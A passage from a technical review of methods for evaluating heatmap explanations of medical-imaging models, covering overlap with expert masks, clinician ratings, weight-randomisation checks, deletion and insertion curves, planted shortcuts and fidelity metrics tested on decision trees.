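Hsu and Yu (2026) report much higher scores in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, with a chance level for each result. They used Gradient SHAP, a method related to Integrated Gradients, to make heatmaps for brain scans of 47 patients. The tumour filled 10.9% of the area but contained 88.2% of the positive heat on average, about eight times the share expected by chance. The hottest pixel was inside the tumour in 97.6% of the slices, compared with 10.9% expected by chance.

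These figures are weak evidence about classifiers, however, because this model's task was to outline the tumour. Hsu and Yu trained it on the same kind of expert outlines that they used to score the heatmaps, so a map of what influenced its output should lie mostly on the tumour. A classifier that learns only from the label "high-grade" is not told where the tumour is.

### When the reference mask is in doubt

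Every overlap score depends on the mask being right. Suppose two radiologists outline the same round lesion as circles with radii of 5 mm and 6 mm, one inside the other. The IoU between them is 25/36, or 0.69, so a heatmap that matched the smaller outline perfectly would score only 0.69 against the larger one. For radii of 20 and 21 mm, the same 1 mm disagreement gives 400/441, or 0.91. The human comparison in CheXlocalize is useful because an IoU of 0.6 is poor if radiologists reach 0.9 with each other, but close to the practical limit if they reach only 0.69.

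To judge what a breast lesion is, a radiologist may also consult the surrounding tissue, which a mask around the lesion leaves out. *Evaluating Explainability* therefore suggests several levels of reference, starting with the lesion's outline and then adding surrounding structures. Eye tracking, which records where radiologists look on the image, could help identify those structures. An evaluator might then report that 40% of the heat lay in the lesion, 30% in the surrounding tissue and 30% elsewhere, instead of counting all 60% outside the lesion as error.

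However, radiologists don't rely on every region they look at. They check healthy areas to rule out abnormalities, and a careful radiologist may look at most of the image. A mask built from every place they looked could be so large that almost any heatmap would overlap it, so the size baseline is even more important for such a mask than for a lesion outline.

Some diseases, such as schizophrenia, have no outline to mark on a scan. Schizophrenia is associated with subtle changes spread across the brain, and researchers still disagree about where they are. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) therefore used the whole brain as the reference mask, with some padding to allow for Grad-CAM's blur. They trained seven networks on MRI scans of 101 patients and 91 healthy people. All seven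 averaged well above 70% accuracy, with no significant difference between them. Yet four failed a very lenient test that required at least half of the heat to fall inside the brain.

The skull had already been removed from the scans, so much of the heat in those four networks' heatmaps lay over empty background. Jelitzki and colleagues suggest that the networks may have memorised the dataset, but faulty or very coarse heatmaps could produce the same result.

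Passing the test isn't strong evidence either, because a map that covered the brain evenly would pass. The team therefore also checked whether the heat was centred in a similar place from person to person, and whether that place differed between patients and healthy controls. Only two networks met all three conditions. The 1% of locations where heat differed most between patients and controls did not overlap between these two networks. A looser comparison found agreement mainly in the right frontal lobe.

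Jelitzki and colleagues treat their maps' agreement with earlier brain research as support for their approach. This support is weak because that research implicates frontal, temporal, insular and deeper regions, and many different maps would match at least one of them.

### What clinicians make of the maps

Overlap scores are meant to substitute for expert judgement, and two surveys of neurosurgeons tested how well they do. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, asked six neurosurgeons how closely heatmaps of brain tumours matched their clinical judgement. Their average ratings correlated at 0.43 with relevance mass accuracy and only 0.26 with IoU. Average IoU for all 16 explanation methods lay between 0.02 and 0.08, which left little room to distinguish good maps from bad ones.

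The two meanings of plausibility can give very different results for the same method. SmoothGrad got the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1, although only 16% of its heat lay inside the tumour. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, had 40% of its heat there but got a rating of 0.1. The comparison is rough because the surgeons rated maps for only two patients, while the overlap figures are averages over the test set.

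One surgeon's comment suggests a reason for the mismatch. A brain MRI examination includes several types of scan, which show different properties of the tissue, and a mask records where the tumour is but not which scan a surgeon would look at first. The surgeon thought that one heatmap marked the tumour very well on one type of scan, but gave it 75 out of 100 for putting too little weight on the contrast-enhanced scan.

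To allow for this, the team developed a score called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

$$\mathrm{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\,\mathrm{RMA}_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

$\mathrm{RMA}_m$ is relevance mass accuracy on scan type $m$, and $\varphi_m$ is the weight of that type. If a heatmap has 10% of its heat inside the tumour on a scan with weight 0.8 and 90% on a scan with weight 0.2, its MSFI is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. The weights come from how much the model's accuracy depends on each scan type, so MSFI does not purely measure agreement with doctors. In a larger survey of 30 neurosurgeons, MSFI correlated with their ratings at 0.59, barely higher than the 0.57 for plain relevance mass accuracy.

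The surgeons also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.16 in the small survey and 0.528 in the larger one, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. Because the surgeons' ratings differed this much, no overlap score could match all of them closely.

Heatmaps sometimes puzzled the neurosurgeons even when the expected area was highlighted. Jin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap marks a place without describing what is abnormal there. A surgeon who sees the tumour highlighted still doesn't know whether the model responded to its irregular edge, its brightness or the swelling around it.

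### Plausible when right, implausible when wrong

A high plausibility score may not be desirable. Jin and colleagues argue that doctors use plausibility to decide whether to trust a prediction, so an explanation helps them only if it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. They call this informative plausibility, and it is one of their five guidelines for clinical explanations. On this view, a developer should not pick the method with the most plausible maps, because a method that always highlights the tumour would reassure doctors even when the prediction is wrong.

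They tested 16 explanation methods on networks that classified gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower-grade or high-grade. They trained five copies of the network, which averaged 89.5% accuracy, and compared the MSFI scores of right and wrong predictions. These are the medians for five of the methods:

| Method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.24 |
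| Feature Ablation | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Deconvolution | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Feature Ablation works like occlusion but blanks out irregular segments of the image. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the Grad-CAM map with pixel-level gradients. Deconvolution is an older gradient method. Guided Grad-CAM had an excellent plausibility score when the model was right, but its maps were almost as plausible when the model was wrong. Occlusion scored much lower on right predictions but was far more informative.

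Six of the 16 methods had significantly higher scores for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. Part of this difference came from tumour grade, because maps of high-grade tumours had higher scores in general. If a model is also correct more often about high-grade tumours, a difference between grades can look like a difference between correct and incorrect predictions. When the team analysed each predicted grade separately, only Occlusion and Feature Ablation still showed a significant difference for high-grade predictions, and no method did for lower-grade ones.

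Even for Occlusion, the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped widely. A clinician sees one map at a time, and a map that scores 0.5 could come from either a right or a wrong prediction. Jin and colleagues concluded that all 16 methods failed.

They repeated the test with 12 methods on knee MRI, where the model had to detect tears in the meniscus, the cartilage pad in the joint. None of the methods showed a significant difference. This test of location was less demanding because the reference boxes marked the whole meniscus, not just the tear, so a map could get credit for highlighting an intact part.

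In the glioma task, plausibility did rise with the model's confidence. MSFI correlated positively with the predicted probability for all 16 methods, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.60. CheXlocalize had found a similar link for Grad-CAM on chest X-rays. On the knee scans, however, the correlations were slightly negative. A heatmap that only reflects the predicted probability adds little, because the clinician can already read that probability on the screen.

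Hsu and Yu report a more encouraging result. Across their 47 patients, the share of heat inside the tumour correlated with how accurately the model outlined the tumour (0.405). Tumour size might account for some of this, since small tumours are harder to outline and also receive less heat by chance, and Hsu and Yu did not divide the share of heat by area.

The type of task may matter more here than the explanation method. When a model outlines a tumour, an error is a wrong location, so a high-fidelity heatmap should often look wrong as well. When a model grades a tumour, the evidence for the right and wrong grades lies in the same place. The model can use the right tissue and still assign the wrong grade, and a high-fidelity heatmap would then be highly plausible despite the error. Failing the test of informative plausibility therefore doesn't prove that an explanation method is faulty, but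 it does mean that clinicians shouldn't use the method's maps to catch grading errors.

These statistics leave out some errors. If a model reports a lesion on a healthy scan, there is no lesion to outline as a reference mask for the heatmap. The mammogram trial could therefore measure overlap only on the half of its images that contained a lesion. The schizophrenia study had a mask for every scan, but it excluded the scans that the networks had misclassified because their maps might highlight regions that don't support a correct prediction. An evaluator would need those maps to learn whether a doctor could have spotted the mistakes.

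## Fidelity as agreement with the model

Fidelity tests compare a heatmap with what the model relied on rather than with a reference mask, so evaluators can run them on healthy scans and wrong predictions, which plausibility scores often leave out. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires a fully faithful heatmap to highlight every region that substantially influences the output, and nothing else. Most maps lose some fidelity both by omitting things the model used and by highlighting things it ignored. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explanations in words, accordingly treats fidelity as a matter of degree.

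### A wrong prediction can have a correct explanation

Poolpol and colleagues tested explanations of a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. They argue that this low accuracy doesn't excuse a poor explanation, because fidelity concerns the trained model and not the task. If the network calls a healthy breast malignant because of a bright blood vessel, a heatmap that highlights the vessel has high fidelity even though the diagnosis is wrong. A network can also classify every scan correctly but have low-fidelity heatmaps, which highlight regions it never used. People can't judge fidelity by eye, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that they may reject a heatmap that correctly shows the network relying on a shortcut.

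### One image or the whole model

A heatmap usually explains one output for one image, and *Evaluating Explainability* calls an explanation's accuracy about a single case or a small group of cases "local fidelity". But people tend to draw wider conclusions from a heatmap. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 dataset in which most positive X-rays carry one hospital's watermark. If a heatmap highlights the watermark and people say the model relies on it, they mean that the model does so on any image with the watermark.

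One heatmap can't show how a model behaves across many images. Suppose 300 X-rays have a watermark. The model might use it on 290 of them, or only on the three where the lungs are hard to read. A heatmap from one of those three could have perfect fidelity and still mislead a reader into thinking the model usually relies on the watermark.

One remedy is to pool the heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their heatmap scores, and combines the rankings over the whole dataset. It then compares the combined rankings of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute of the patient. A region that ranks high for the tested model and the attribute predictor, but low for the balanced model, is a likely shortcut. However, pooling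 doesn't correct systematic errors, so if an explanation method always highlights sharp edges, the pooled ranking will be very stable but just as wrong as the individual heatmaps.

### Scrambling the model's weights

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a heatmap that reflects this learning should change when random numbers replace the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test called parameter randomisation. The evaluator makes a heatmap with the trained network, randomises the weights of the layer nearest the output, makes a new heatmap for the same image, and compares the two. The evaluator then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs. In a variant, the evaluator randomises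 one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact, which shows which layers the heatmap depends on.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, so they passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, did too. A developer can't use such maps to find faults in a network, because a network that has learned nothing produces nearly the same ones.

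The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the evaluator compares the maps. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of scrambling the model. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to about zero almost immediately when it kept them. The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the object's shape appears in the map even when the gradients are random.

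Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Some heatmaps looked very similar to this output. An edge detector would trace the border of a tumour, and a viewer could easily mistake that outline for evidence that the model had found the tumour.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method's heatmaps look the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, they can't explain how the images relate to the labels. Guided Backprop's maps did change here, but they still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten digit.

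Arun and colleagues ran the scrambling test on chest X-rays with an explicit pass mark. They took 50 random pairs of images and calculated the average SSIM between the trained network's heatmaps for the two images in each pair. A method passed if the SSIM between its heatmaps before and after scrambling the whole network was below that average, meaning that scrambling changed the heatmap more than switching to another image did on average.

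For pneumothorax, five of the eight methods failed the scrambling test: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, and XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of pixels. For pneumonia, only Integrated Gradients and XRAI failed. XRAI had the best overlap with the reference masks on both datasets, so anyone choosing a method by overlap would have picked one that failed the test on both.

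Guided Backprop passed on both datasets, although it had failed in 2018. The pass mark may be part of the reason. If a method's maps look alike for different patients, their average SSIM is high and the method can pass easily. Noisy gradient maps differ greatly from patient to patient, so the pass mark is much stricter for them.

### Why a changed map proves little

A method that ignores both the image and the model, and draws fresh random noise each time, passes the scrambling test with an excellent score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to the formula for SSIM, which includes the factor

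$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two independent noise maps have a covariance of about zero. If each variance is 0.04 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, the factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, which counts as almost complete change. A simple consistency check would reveal the problem with this method, since its map changes even when nothing else does.

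Binder and colleagues also show that some similarity between heatmaps from the trained and randomized networks is legitimate while the lower layers are intact. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layers, trained or random, can use it, so the lake should stay dark in both heatmaps. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the team scrambled single layers of such a network, its outputs often remained strongly correlated with the original outputs, so a high-fidelity map should have stayed similar too.

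If a map barely changes when the whole network is randomized, that is therefore good evidence that the explanation method has failed, but the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass. Guided Backprop even did better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image instead of randomizing the network.

A mean correlation near zero can also hide strong correlations for individual images. In *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, Hassan, Hathah and colleagues (2026) scrambled the weights of a network that detects brain tumours on MRI and compared Grad-CAM maps from before and after for 200 images. The mean rank correlation was within 0.04 of zero for both classes, which they take as confirmation that the maps depend on the learned weights. But the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.44. If the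 correlations were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the images had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5.

### Removing and restoring parts of the image

Deletion tests change the image without changing the model. If a heatmap's highest-scoring regions are the ones that mattered, removing them should quickly lower the model's output. The evaluator ranks the regions by heatmap score, covers the top few, reruns the model and records the probability of the class that the heatmap explains. Repeating this until the whole image is covered gives a curve of probability against the share of the image removed.

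Suppose two heatmaps of the same image give these probabilities:

| Image removed | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. With straight lines between the points, each step contributes its width, 0.25, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. This amounts to halving the first and last values and adding the others in full:

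$$\text{Map A: } 0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) \approx 0.29$$

$$\text{Map B: } 0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.55$$

A lower area is better, so map A has higher fidelity on this test. Both curves start and end at the same values, but map A has the lower area because the probability falls earlier. Removing the first quarter of the image lowers the probability by 0.60 with map A and by only 0.10 with map B.

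Poolpol and colleagues credit Petsiuk and co-workers with popularising deletion and insertion curves. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring regions first. The model's predicted probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree because deletion measures whether a region is necessary for the prediction when the rest of the image is present, while insertion measures whether the region is sufficient by itself. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and either lung alone is enough for the model to predict 0.90. If the evaluator deletes the left lung, the probability stays at 0.90, and the heatmap looks wrong for having highlighted that lung. If the evaluator instead adds the left lung to an empty image, the probability jumps to 0.90, and the heatmap looks right.

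*Soft-CAM* (2025) applies deletion to real medical images. It enlarges each heatmap to the size of the image, divides it into patches of 33 by 33 pixels, ranks the patches by average score and covers them one by one. It records the relative drop in the model's confidence, which makes images with different starting probabilities easier to compare. It uses only correctly classified images, although the definition of fidelity doesn't require this.

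An area is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some models lose confidence quickly whatever the evaluator removes. Poolpol and colleagues therefore included a random ordering of the patches. Their network was a transformer, so they could remove a patch by blocking the network from attending to it, without painting over the scan. The results for three of their methods were:

| Order of patches | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
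|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.531 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |

GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout both combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients. GMAR's insertion score was hardly better than random, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Yet in the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, GMAR's map highlighted the lesion, as the other two maps did.

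Some researchers test a single fraction of pixels instead of drawing a whole curve. Hassan and colleagues covered the 10% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores, and the network's confidence fell by about 0.45. Covering a random 10% lowered it by about 0.10, and covering the lowest-scoring 10% lowered it by about 0.05. This is much stronger evidence than their scrambling result because it shows that the highlighted pixels affected the output more than others did.

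In the mammogram trial in *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago and co-authors also used a single cut, masking the hottest region of each heatmap and then rerunning the lesion detector. The detector's accuracy fell when they masked the regions Ablation CAM highlighted but not when they masked those Eigen CAM highlighted, which suggests that the detector relied on something in the Ablation CAM regions. They acknowledge that accuracy can fall for reasons other than a change in the model's reasoning.

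They also count a large change in the heatmap after masking as a sign of high fidelity, even in an example where the prediction stayed the same. This is weak evidence because an unchanged prediction means the masked region wasn't necessary for it, and the new heatmap may only show that the explanation method is sensitive to changes in the image.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses both removal and overlap to test heatmaps from medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It covers 256 patches one at a time to check whether the high-scoring ones matter, and it compares the heatmaps with lesion boxes and with radiologists' outlines. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these three checks, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed them all. Only the patch test measures fidelity, so a model that failed on overlap alone might still have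 had heatmaps that accurately showed the evidence it used, even if it used the wrong evidence.

### Retraining after removal

A deletion curve can fall even when the removed pixels were unimportant. A network trained on ordinary X-rays may lose confidence in an image with grey squares over it simply because its training data contained no such images. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids this problem by training new networks on the damaged images. The evaluator makes a heatmap for every training and test image and blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in each, for example the top half. The evaluator then trains a new network on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. If the heatmaps are good, accuracy should fall further than it does after blanking out random pixels. Poolpol and colleagues report that Hooker and co-workers, who proposed the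 test, found that several explanation methods performed close to random.

But ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the original model. It measures whether the removed pixels held information about the label that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. Suppose the original network diagnosed pneumonia from a text marker, and its heatmaps correctly highlighted the marker. Once the markers are removed, a new network can learn from the lungs and do nearly as well. ROAR would then give the heatmaps a poor score even though they were right about the original network. It is better suited to finding which parts of an image are informative than to checking the explanation of a particular device.

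### Models with a known answer

In removal tests, evaluators infer what a model relied on from its behaviour. They can avoid this inference by using a model whose reasoning they already know, such as a decision tree or a linear model. *Evaluating Explainability* calls this a white-box check.

Suppose a linear model of three pixels has weights 2, 0 and −1, and an image has brightness values 1, 5 and 3. The model's score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 − 1 × 3 = −1. The middle pixel is the brightest but has no influence on the score, so an explanation method fails if it highlights that pixel. The gradient assigns the pixels 2, 0 and −1, which is how fast the score changes with each one. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns them 2, 0 and −3, which is how much each one contributed to the score. Both are correct, so even with a fully transparent model, an evaluator has to decide whether "relied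 on" refers to the rate of change or the contribution.

However, a method that works on three pixels or a small tree may fail on a deep network. To test a method on a real network, evaluators can plant a feature in the training data for the network to use as a shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a non-medical example, in which training pictures of cars had a small white square in the corner. The network was 98% accurate with the square and 63% accurate without it, which confirms that it had learned to use the square. On images with the square, the hottest pixel fell inside it in 96% of plain gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps.

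On images without the square, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. The network may treat the missing square as evidence against a car, or Grad-CAM may be highlighting a corner that had no effect on the output. We can't tell which from this test, because the correct explanation is known only for images with the square.

### Planted shortcuts in X-rays

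Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with medical images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five bone-age categories and to grade arthritis on knee X-rays. They altered the training images of one category by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH" or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

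To check that a network used its shortcut, they took images that had no shortcut and that the network had not placed in the category linked with it, added the shortcut, and counted how often the network switched to that category. They called a network a shortcut model if it switched more than 85% of the time. Their normal models switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

They then made heatmaps of tagged images with both kinds of model, and used SSIM to compare each one with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A good explanation method should score high for the shortcut model, which used the tag, and low for the normal model, which ignored it:

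| Method | Hand: shortcut model | Hand: normal model | Knee: shortcut model | Knee: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The methods detect the tag when the model uses it, but they sometimes also flag it when the model doesn't. SmoothGrad's scores on knee images were almost the same whether or not the model used the tag. SSIM inflates all these scores because it counts two dark patches as a perfect match, and most of the ideal map is dark. The difference between the two models' scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

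Guided Backprop had the highest scores for both the shortcut models and the normal models, although it had failed the scrambling test in 2018. Printed letters have many sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges would highlight the tag for either kind of model.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. Scores for the shortcut models on hand X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the evaluators knew what to look for.

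In practice, an engineer may not suspect a tag and may look only at untagged images. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' heatmaps of untagged hand X-rays. Guided Backprop's maps were similar (SSIM 0.75), so the engineer would have no warning. The other methods' maps differed more (SSIM 0.35 to 0.39), but this would not help the engineer much, because nothing in an untagged image suggests a tag, and retraining alone can change heatmaps considerably. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this work, found that explanations often contain substantial information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people often can't see.

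A study with 200 participants, many of them familiar with machine learning, supports this. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the model that relied on a shortcut a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about shortcuts. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept that the user names.

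Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reported more favourable results in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, which tested whether explanations can reveal shortcuts. They found that SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier with built-in explanations, did best and could reliably identify faulty models. This doesn't contradict the X-ray results above, because Adebayo and colleagues tested neither method.

*Attri-Net* (2024) also tests an explanation of the whole model. Its developers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in chest X-rays with an enlarged heart. The model's overall picture of that condition then clearly showed the text, so a developer could notice it without first finding an X-ray that contained it. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs (oedema), although the developers had not planted it for that condition. They suggest this is because the two conditions often occur together.

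Most disease has softer edges than planted tags and no fixed shape, so *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests explanations on real findings for which the answer is known. It starts with chest X-rays on which experts have boxed the evidence, uses an image-editing model to alter the boxed area, and keeps only the cases where the edit shows that the area drives the vision-language model's prediction. A heatmap that misses the box in these cases has missed an area that affected the prediction. But the selection drops every case where the model ignored the experts' evidence, so the benchmark is of little use for testing how well explanations reveal shortcuts.

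### What a pass supports

Each test rests on an assumption, and a pass supports only a limited claim:

| Test | Main assumption | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights | The change in the map is not just noise | The heatmap depends in some way on what the model learned |
| Deletion | The output falls because evidence is missing, not because the image looks strange | The highlighted regions affect this output more than other regions do |
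| Insertion | The model reacts normally to a mostly empty image | The highlighted regions are enough to restore much of the output |
| ROAR | The new network looks for the same evidence as the old one | The highlighted regions hold information that is hard to replace |
| Transparent model | The method works the same way on more complex models | The method gives the right answer for that simple model |
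| Planted shortcut | The method handles natural evidence as well as it handles the planted feature | The method can reveal that kind of shortcut in images that contain it |

A planted-shortcut test is evidence of an explanation method's fidelity only if the evaluator also tests the method on a model that ignores the shortcut. In the X-ray study, Guided Backprop would have looked like the best method if the normal models had not been included.

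These results do not automatically carry over to another model. A manufacturer that retrains its network has to repeat the tests, even if it keeps the same explanation method. Deletion and insertion tests provide the most direct evidence for a claim about one patient's heatmap, because they use that patient's image and the unaltered model.

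## How far fidelity tests can be trusted

In a deletion test, the model's output may fall because the altered image is unlike the training data, and not because evidence is missing. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. If a black square covers part of a lung and the predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the deletion curve can't show whether the hidden lung tissue or the unfamiliar black square caused the drop.

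*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushes a model's outputs towards unrelated classes and makes the model worse at using the parts still visible. This bias also affects explanation methods that cover parts of the image, such as LIME. It made LIME's explanations inconsistent and impossible to tell from random ones.

### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

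Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the method of removal matters. They split 1,022 single-breast MRI samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their network was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices.

The study compared seven explanation methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the transformer's attention weights. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR use gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over each feature map.

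The team removed patches in four ways. Black and white masking filled them with values darker or brighter than anything in the test scans. Minimum-intensity replacement used the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking left the pixels alone and stopped the network from using the patch. These are the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
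|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for random removal, and the confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. An evaluator who tried only black masking would conclude that none of these maps was much use. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 against 0.512 for random removal, and the intervals are far apart.

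Grad-CAM's score hardly changes from column to column, and most of the change is in the random row. A network that gave the same output for every image would average 0.33 over the three classes, because its three probabilities add up to 1. Random black masking gives 0.355, so a few black patches anywhere seem to remove most of the information the network was using to classify the scan. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to out-of-distribution effects. The third column supports their explanation, because filling the patches with the scan's own darkest value, instead of an impossible one, restores most of the gap between Grad-CAM and random removal.

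They also conclude that the methods' ranking depends on how the patches are removed. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places but never differ by more than 0.010. The paper gives two areas for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, so its rank is uncertain.

Poolpol and colleagues accept a network with only 57% accuracy because fidelity is defined relative to the model, but they leave open whether the same methods would score best on a more accurate network. When a network's confidence is low to begin with, it also can't fall as far, which makes good maps harder to tell from bad ones.

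### How attention masking works

A transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each list with a weighted average of information from all the patches. The weights come from a softmax over relevance scores, so three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Attention masking typically sets the removed patch's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. If the first patch is removed, the other two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the network computes its answer from them alone, with no black square in place of the first. Removing an unimportant patch therefore does little harm, so random removal lowers the confidence slowly. A good map can lower it faster, which is why attention masking separates the methods better.

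*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that a similar step, dropping the patches from the transformer's input, greatly reduces the bias. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters pass over every pixel and need a value at each one. Even a transformer may behave oddly with most of its patches missing if it wasn't trained on such inputs, so attention masking doesn't guarantee an unbiased test.

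### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

Deletion tests track the network's confidence in one class, which favours maps made for that class. A Grad-CAM map explains one class, so the maps for "malignant" and "benign" can differ on the same scan. Last-layer attention and attention rollout give a single map, whichever class the user asks about. If a scan shows a suspicious mass and a harmless cyst, and both influenced the output, such a map may rightly highlight both, but removing the cyst won't lower the probability of "malignant".

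For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues also made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes and ignoring the sign of the gradients. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below random removal. Last-layer attention had 0.407, so Grad-CAM did clearly better than it in the original comparison but clearly worse once both methods were class-agnostic.

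Part of Grad-CAM's lead thus seems to come from being class-specific. The averaging may also have damaged the maps, and the team doesn't claim it is the best way to make a class-agnostic version. The class-specific result is the relevant one for a clinician who asks why the model predicted "malignant". Researchers who want to know whether gradients add anything to attention weights can use the matched comparison.

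### Checking the metrics on a decision tree

The breast MRI study shows that fidelity tests disagree, but it can't show which of them is right because nobody knows the correct map for that network. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) avoided this problem by using decision trees, for which the correct map is known. A tree makes its prediction by checking a series of single pixels. It might check whether pixel 40 is brighter than 0.5, then whether pixel 900 is brighter than 0.2, and then predict 0.75. The correct map for that image highlights only those two pixels, so a sound metric should give that map a perfect score.

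They trained trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images containing circles, squares and crosses. The task was to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contained. One set had black backgrounds, where a blacked-out pixel rarely looks out of place. The other had textured backgrounds, where it does. They then scored the trees' own explanations with four existing metrics:

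| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

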